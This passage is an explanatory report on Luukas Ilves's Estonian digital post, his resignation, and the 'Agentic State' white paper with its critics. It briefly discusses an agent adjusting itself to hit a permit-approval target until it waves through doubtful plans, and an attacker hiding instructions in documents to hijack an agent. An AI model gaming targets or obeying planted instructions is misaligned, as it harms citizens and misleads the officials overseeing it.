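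Ilves did not run any of these organisations, two of which were private companies, but his brief included national cyber security and the quality of public digital services. He does not seem to have replied publicly to criticism over these cases. RIA responded by tightening its supervision. It inspected the security of family doctors' systems, found it far from adequate, and began random checks against the national information security standard, which is compulsory for about 3,500 organisations.

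In February 2024, his last month in the job, RIA recorded 439 incidents with an impact, the highest monthly count in a year, according to its *There were two major waves of malware and phishing emails in Estonia* (2024). Most involved phishing, but technical faults and attacks at several state agencies also disrupted some online services.

### His resignation and the search for a successor

Ilves announced his resignation on 19 February 2024 and left the post at the end of the month, less than halfway through the five-year term. He stayed at the ministry as an adviser to its secretary general. ERR's reports on the search for a successor do not give a reason for his departure. In March he became a candidate for the European Parliament, but there is no evidence that he resigned in order to run.

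The ministry struggled to replace him. Applications for the first competition closed on 7 March, according to Riigikantselei's *Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeeriumi digiarengu asekantsler* (2024). The selectors shortlisted twelve candidates and began contract talks with one, who took another job. Riisalo then proposed accepting applicants with only a bachelor's degree, to widen the pool, but the second competition produced nobody suitable. The third attracted nearly a dozen applicants and had reached its final stages when the government reorganised the ministries.

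A prime minister's order of 15 August 2024 put Liisa Pakosta, the justice minister, in charge of the digital field, according to the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *Digiühiskonna programm 2025-2028* (2026). That autumn she said that the post might disappear in its existing form. She explained in ERR News' *Replacement deputy secretary general for digital development may be scrapped* that the government wanted fewer managers and layers of management, and she doubted that the state could find someone able to handle digital services, telecoms and cyber security together at a public sector salary.

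Her second argument was stronger, since three competitions had just failed to fill the job. The first fits less well with what followed, because the government replaced one deputy secretary general with two. One would run the digital state. Riigikantselei's *Justiits- ja Digiministeeriumi digitaristu ja küberturvalisuse asekantsler* advertised the other post, which would take over cyber security, networks and the merging of basic IT services. Ilves had been given the merging task in 2021, and it was still unfinished. Applications for both posts closed on 10 January 2025. Candidates needed a degree in technology, so Ilves, who had studied international relations, would probably not have qualified.

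The Government Office had to readvertise the digital state job, with a new deadline of 9 April 2025. Lauri Luht now holds it, and prepared the reform that the government approved in 2026, according to ERR News' *'Historic' Estonia e-state reform targets efficiency, not cuts*. The reform will reduce the number of state IT agencies from ten to six, cut about 200 jobs and move core IT services to RIA. It will also bar agencies from building systems that duplicate central ones. This gives the centre some of the power over other agencies that Sikkut had asked for when he handed the job to Ilves.

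## What has he done and written since leaving the post in 2024?

After leaving the civil service, Ilves stood for the European Parliament in June 2024 as a Reform Party candidate, campaigning on security and Europe's lag in AI. He won 5,157 votes and came fourth on the party's list, which was not enough for a seat.

He also became an adviser to Mykhailo Fedorov, the Ukrainian deputy prime minister with whom he had presented Estonia's government app in Davos. He was advising Fedorov on AI and digital transformation in October 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*. The role had ended by about late November 2026, when a summary of his interview with the news agency RBC-Ukraine, *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"*, described him as a former adviser. It is unclear which Ukrainian decisions, if any, resulted from his advice.

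In Tallinn he has been a fellow at the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank. From October 2026 he was also to work on bringing AI into the public sector as part of the council of Eesti.ai, according to Äripäev's *Luukas Ilves hakkab Eesti.ai nõukojas vedama tehisaru rakendamist* (2026). The government and leading entrepreneurs launched Eesti.ai in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI in Estonia. The role gives him a chance to apply ideas he has written about over the past two years.

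### The argument of "The Agentic State"

His main work of this period began as a white paper published in May 2025 by the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which the World Economic Forum and a German partner had founded the year before. Ilves was the lead author, with contributions from Manuel Kilian, who runs the centre; Tiago Peixoto of the World Bank; and Ott Velsberg, the Estonian government's chief data officer.

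In *The Agentic State* (2025), Ilves, Kilian and colleagues argued that earlier rounds of digitisation replaced paper forms with online ones but left the organisation of government unchanged. They expect AI agents to change that organisation, because agents can carry out a task from start to finish and make some of the judgements along the way. They consider this shift as significant as the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century, which they think reflected the technology and organisational ideas of the Industrial Revolution.

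The comparison is a forecast, since Ilves told RBC-Ukraine in 2026 that his initiative was following hundreds of cases of agents in government but that no country had yet made the systemic change he had in mind. The white paper describes the new state as "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic; real-time, not predictable". Such a state could lose consistency and predictability, which are much of the reason for having a bureaucracy. They let people know the rules in advance and complain when an office treats two similar cases differently.

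The white paper divides government into ten "layers", such as service delivery, crisis response and procurement. For each, the authors describe present practice, a vision and open questions. They say they are fairly optimistic about how reliable the technology will become, though they do not count on breakthroughs. They also warn that many AI projects, as organisations now run them, are bound to fail, and mention Klarna, a payments company that went back to hiring people after trying to put AI first.

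Version 1.0, which its authors called a starting point, leaves out several large subjects, including AI safety, ethics and regulation, the effect of AI on politics and the media, and what heavy use of AI does to a country's sovereignty. Setting limits is reasonable in a first draft, but safety is hard to separate from a proposal to let software decide benefit claims, because whether a government should adopt the design depends on how often the software fails and what happens when it does.

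In the white paper, Ilves and his co-authors write that governments that have mastered technology outperform the rest in cost, efficiency and results by multiples rather than a few per cent, and they refer readers to his "The end of bureaucracy" (2025). That May, he devoted the first half of a conference talk with his father, Ilves and Ilves's *What's next?* (2025), to government effectiveness and the second half to the Agentic State. But a simple comparison of countries will credit technology with some of what good government achieved, because countries that run good digital services, Estonia included, often have capable and fairly honest administrations anyway. Ilves and his co-authors partly concede this in the white paper, writing that technology works only together with deep institutional reform.

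In his other essay from that spring, "What if the EU Was Really Serious About AI?" (April 2025), he returned to the European theme of his campaign.

### How an agent would handle a building permit

The layer on internal workflows shows most clearly what Ilves and his co-authors want to change. They write that governments today often copy a paper process into digital form and gain little from it. In a survey from Appian, a company that sells software for automating such processes, 94% of British civil servants reported inefficient processes. Ordinary automation follows fixed rules, so it fails when a case needs judgement or when the facts are scattered across old registers, scanned documents and handwritten notes.

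Under the white paper's proposal, officials would give an agent a goal instead of programming each step. The paper's example is to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. The agent would read each application, including any scanned drawings and letters, check it against the rules and issue a draft permit. It would pass only the most complex or novel cases to a human expert. It would also track its own results and change its methods when it fell behind the target. Civil servants would supervise important decisions and adjust the targets.

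This would be a real improvement for applicants who now wait months for an answer to a simple request. Ilves's best example of something similar in practice is DIAM, a Ukrainian application. He told RBC-Ukraine that it had cut the time to get a construction certificate to 15 minutes, which he said would have been impossible without AI. That figure is his own, and it doesn't show how many of the certificates were correct.

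The weak point is the target, which is to approve 90% of permits within ten days rather than to decide 90% of applications in that time. An agent that keeps adjusting itself to reach that figure could gradually start approving doubtful plans. The instruction to enforce zoning rigorously is meant to prevent this, but poor enforcement is harder for a ministry to measure than days and may go unnoticed until a neighbour sues.

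Another example in the white paper is an agent that processes routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy and explains each decision in plain language. At 97%, an agency with a million claims a year would get 30,000 wrong. That could still be fewer errors than officials make now, but Ilves and his co-authors give no human error rate for comparison.

They do ask some of the hard questions themselves, including when an agent's output counts as a legitimate act of the state, and whether the "right to a human" should be absolute or come with a drawback, such as a longer wait, to discourage overuse. Such a drawback is hard to reconcile with the Council of Europe recommendation that Ilves's committee had prepared six years earlier, which treats the right to contest an automated decision as one that people cannot waive. An extra two-month wait would not abolish the right, but a claimant who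 needs the money this week couldn't really use it.

### What the October version added

Ilves and Kilian presented a longer version at the Tallinn Digital Summit on 9 October 2025. More than 20 people contributed, including Fedorov, former US deputy chief technology officer Jennifer Pahlka, and Liisa Pakosta, the Estonian minister who had abolished Ilves's old post in its existing form. The longer version has twelve layers, six for the work of government and six for what that work depends on.

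| May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Service delivery and user experience | Public service design |
| Internal workflows | Government workflows |
| Policy and rulemaking | Policy and rulemaking |
| Compliance and reporting | Regulatory compliance |
| Crisis response and resilience | Crisis response |
| Public procurement | Public procurement |
| Data governance, management and operations | Data and privacy |
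| Tech stack | Technical infrastructure |
| Leadership; workforce and culture (two layers) | People, culture and leadership |
| | Agent governance |
| | Cybersecurity |
| | Public finance |

The new layers fill part of the gap that version 1.0 left. Under agent governance, an agency would keep cryptographic audit trails, which make later tampering detectable, and record a structured explanation of each decision. It would also have a clear route for passing a case up to a human, according to ComplexDiscovery. Yamen Ajjour's *Vision Paper*, a reader's summary, adds that the legal framework ties an agent's actions to an authorised official and that citizens can appeal.

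The cybersecurity layer deals with attacks specific to agents. An attacker could hide instructions in a document to control the agent that reads it, impersonate an agent, or use one agent to obtain another's access rights. The proposed defence is to give every agent a cryptographic identity, watch its behaviour continuously, and isolate any that seem compromised while essential services keep running.

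These measures are sensible, and any government using agents would need most of them, but they do not establish when a decision should not be left to an agent at all. An audit trail, like Guardtime's hashes, can prove that nobody has altered the record of a decision, but not that the decision was right.

### Objections and replies

#### Data quality

Version 1.0 promises that agents can work with imperfect data, which would spare agencies much of the cleaning that has held up earlier projects. Agents can handle untidy data, such as a scanned letter or two registers that write dates differently, but they may not notice data that is wrong. When a faulty program put entries into the wrong Estonian patients' medical histories, the entries looked normal, and an agent would probably have accepted them. To address this, Version 1.0 proposes in its chapter on data that every major public dataset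 should have a named steward, published standards of accuracy and automatic checks. This is a good answer, but it brings back much of the work that agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Accountability

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews with civil servants, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner found that AI agents make three familiar problems of public administration worse. Agents require continuous oversight, closer work between the people who set the rules and the people who run the systems, and coordination between departments. Estonia has long struggled with the last of these, as Siim Sikkut, Ilves's predecessor, complained when he left.

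In response, the October version proposes making a human official legally responsible for what the agent does. How much this helps depends on how many decisions each official is responsible for. An official who is responsible for thousands of permits a month but has read only a few dozen is responsible mainly in name. Version 1.0, by contrast, asks when human review becomes unnecessary overhead and whether agencies should have to justify insisting on it.

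#### Many agents at once

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls the October paper "highly speculative" and imagines a disaster in 2028 in which each AI agent does exactly what its owner wanted. A bug takes down a large internet provider. Companies' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere, agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, and firms switch to their own machines. Electricity demand jumps, so agents at the power companies cut supply.

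The October paper's plan to isolate compromised agents would not help much here, because none of these agents is compromised. The essay's suggestions fit the problem better. They include publishing tests of how different companies' models behave together and giving agents a universal identification system.

Ilves answers general worries about risk by saying that the greatest danger is doing nothing. He told RBC-Ukraine that attackers already use agents to break into systems and deceive people, so defenders have to react at the same speed and need reliable ways to verify the identity of people and machines. This is a strong argument for using AI in cyber defence, but a much weaker one for using agents to award benefits or rewrite regulations. A government that waits two years to use agents for those tasks loses some efficiency but can then copy whatever has worked elsewhere.

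Ordinary use could also overwhelm agencies, which may receive far more applications and appeals than they can handle if everyone has an agent that can fill in forms. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), Schmitz, Hammond and Chan warn that measures against such surges could reduce fair access. Version 1.0 raises the concern that richer people will have better agents, and the question of whether governments should offer everyone a basic one. That would help poorer applicants but also add to the surge in applications.

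#### Trust

Under Estonia's development plans, dealing with the state is to become "invisible" by 2030, with services running automatically in the background. *Mugavuse ja vabaduse vahetuskaup ehk Miks Eesti nähtamatu e-riik mind murelikuks teeb?* (Sirp, 2026) describes how its writer liked this convenience at first but became worried while researching a master's thesis on it. The title calls it a trade of freedom for convenience. The article is not aimed at Ilves, but the idea it discusses is close to his. In version 1.0, an agent might pick out people who would benefit from a training course, contact them, and learn over time which kinds of message work best on each of them.

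Ilves and his co-authors answer that people should control how their data is used through detailed consent, and that such prompting can help "without becoming intrusive" if governments do it well. Consent is harder to rely on here than they suggest, because people can't choose another state the way they can refuse a shop's offers and go elsewhere. Someone who never notices a service also has little chance to object to it.

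### An identity number for software

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that the country would give AI agents official digital identities. One aim was to let the government track decisions made by AI systems, according to Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Another was to let people use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity, as Stan reported in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026). According to some headlines, Estonia was granting legal rights to bots. Tiit Riisalo, the last minister Ilves had served under, mused about the first official non-human member of society.

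Ilves thought nearly all of this missed the point. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), he explained the plan through the personal code, the eleven digits that every Estonian resident has. The code is not secret, and knowing someone else's is useless without their card and PIN. Every register and bank uses it, like an address, to refer to the same person. Estonians also use these codes to act for each other. An accountant, for example, files a company's taxes by logging in as herself, with rights the company has granted her. The system records who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves counted at least 191 separate permissions he could give for tax and customs reporting alone.

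An agent has no such place in the system. If it files a tax return today with its owner's login, the tax authority sees only the owner. Under the design Ilves described in August, a person could request a second code, probably beginning with 9, which would be linked to them and kept in a separate register. They could then attach limited permissions to the code, such as permission to prepare a tax return but not submit it. The agent would gain no rights of its own. Ilves stressed that these were his personal reflections and not government policy.

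This is the most convincing of his recent proposals, because it extends something that already works and solves a problem people have now. It also gives the accountability part of "The Agentic State" a practical basis. But as Ilves described it, the code belongs to the person, not the software, and might serve dozens of agents. It would show that one of someone's agents filed the return, but investigators would need further records to find out which one and why it made a mistake. The code also wouldn't stop an agent from doing something foolish within its permissions.

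### Results and targets

The evidence that agents improve government is still thin. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, write that the Agentic State is quickly becoming a reality. They cite Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat, a similar system in Abu Dhabi, and Estonia's Bürokratt. But they also cite a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, most of which did not specify the system studied. This omission matters because results from a chatbot that answers questions are weak evidence of how an agent that issues permits would perform.

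Ilves has helped collect cases, including in a 2026 inventory of Estonian projects he wrote with Velsberg. His initiative also runs a public tracker, The Agentic State's *Observatory*. An automated system updates it daily, and it carries a warning that its AI-assessed entries may contain errors. The tracker is useful for seeing what governments are trying, but less useful as proof that the projects work.

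In the RBC-Ukraine interview, he said that civil servants in Singapore had built hundreds of applications with AI and that every government body in the United Arab Emirates had at least one working agent. These figures measure how much governments use AI but don't show whether services improved. He expected savings of time and money within one or two years and full results several years later. He also said that Ukraine was ahead of Estonia in many respects, especially in its internal platforms, and that Estonia still had no agentic government app. He dismissed the race to be first as mostly marketing, although Fedorov had said in September 2025 that Ukraine wanted to be the first agentic state.

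Estonia's own programme consists largely of targets so far. In April 2026 the Eesti.ai council started 15 projects, including one to train 100,000 people to work with AI within 18 months, according to Delovye Vedomosti, Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper. That is about one in 14 residents. Six months later, the Government Office was still looking for a company to build and run the training platform, produce 1,000 short lessons and find at least 50 qualified trainers, according to Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026). The €10 million budget comes to about €100 per person.

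On 22 October the education ministry asked why the state needed a new AI training portal, according to Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026). The state already had an education portal, a system for continuing education and a Digital State Academy with online courses for public employees. Triin Laasi-Õige, the ministry's secretary general, wanted the Government Office to assess whether it could expand or connect these first. Ilves had joined the work on public-sector AI only that month, and there is no sign that the portal was his idea. But he will have to deal with similar disputes over which public body builds what, which better AI will not settle.
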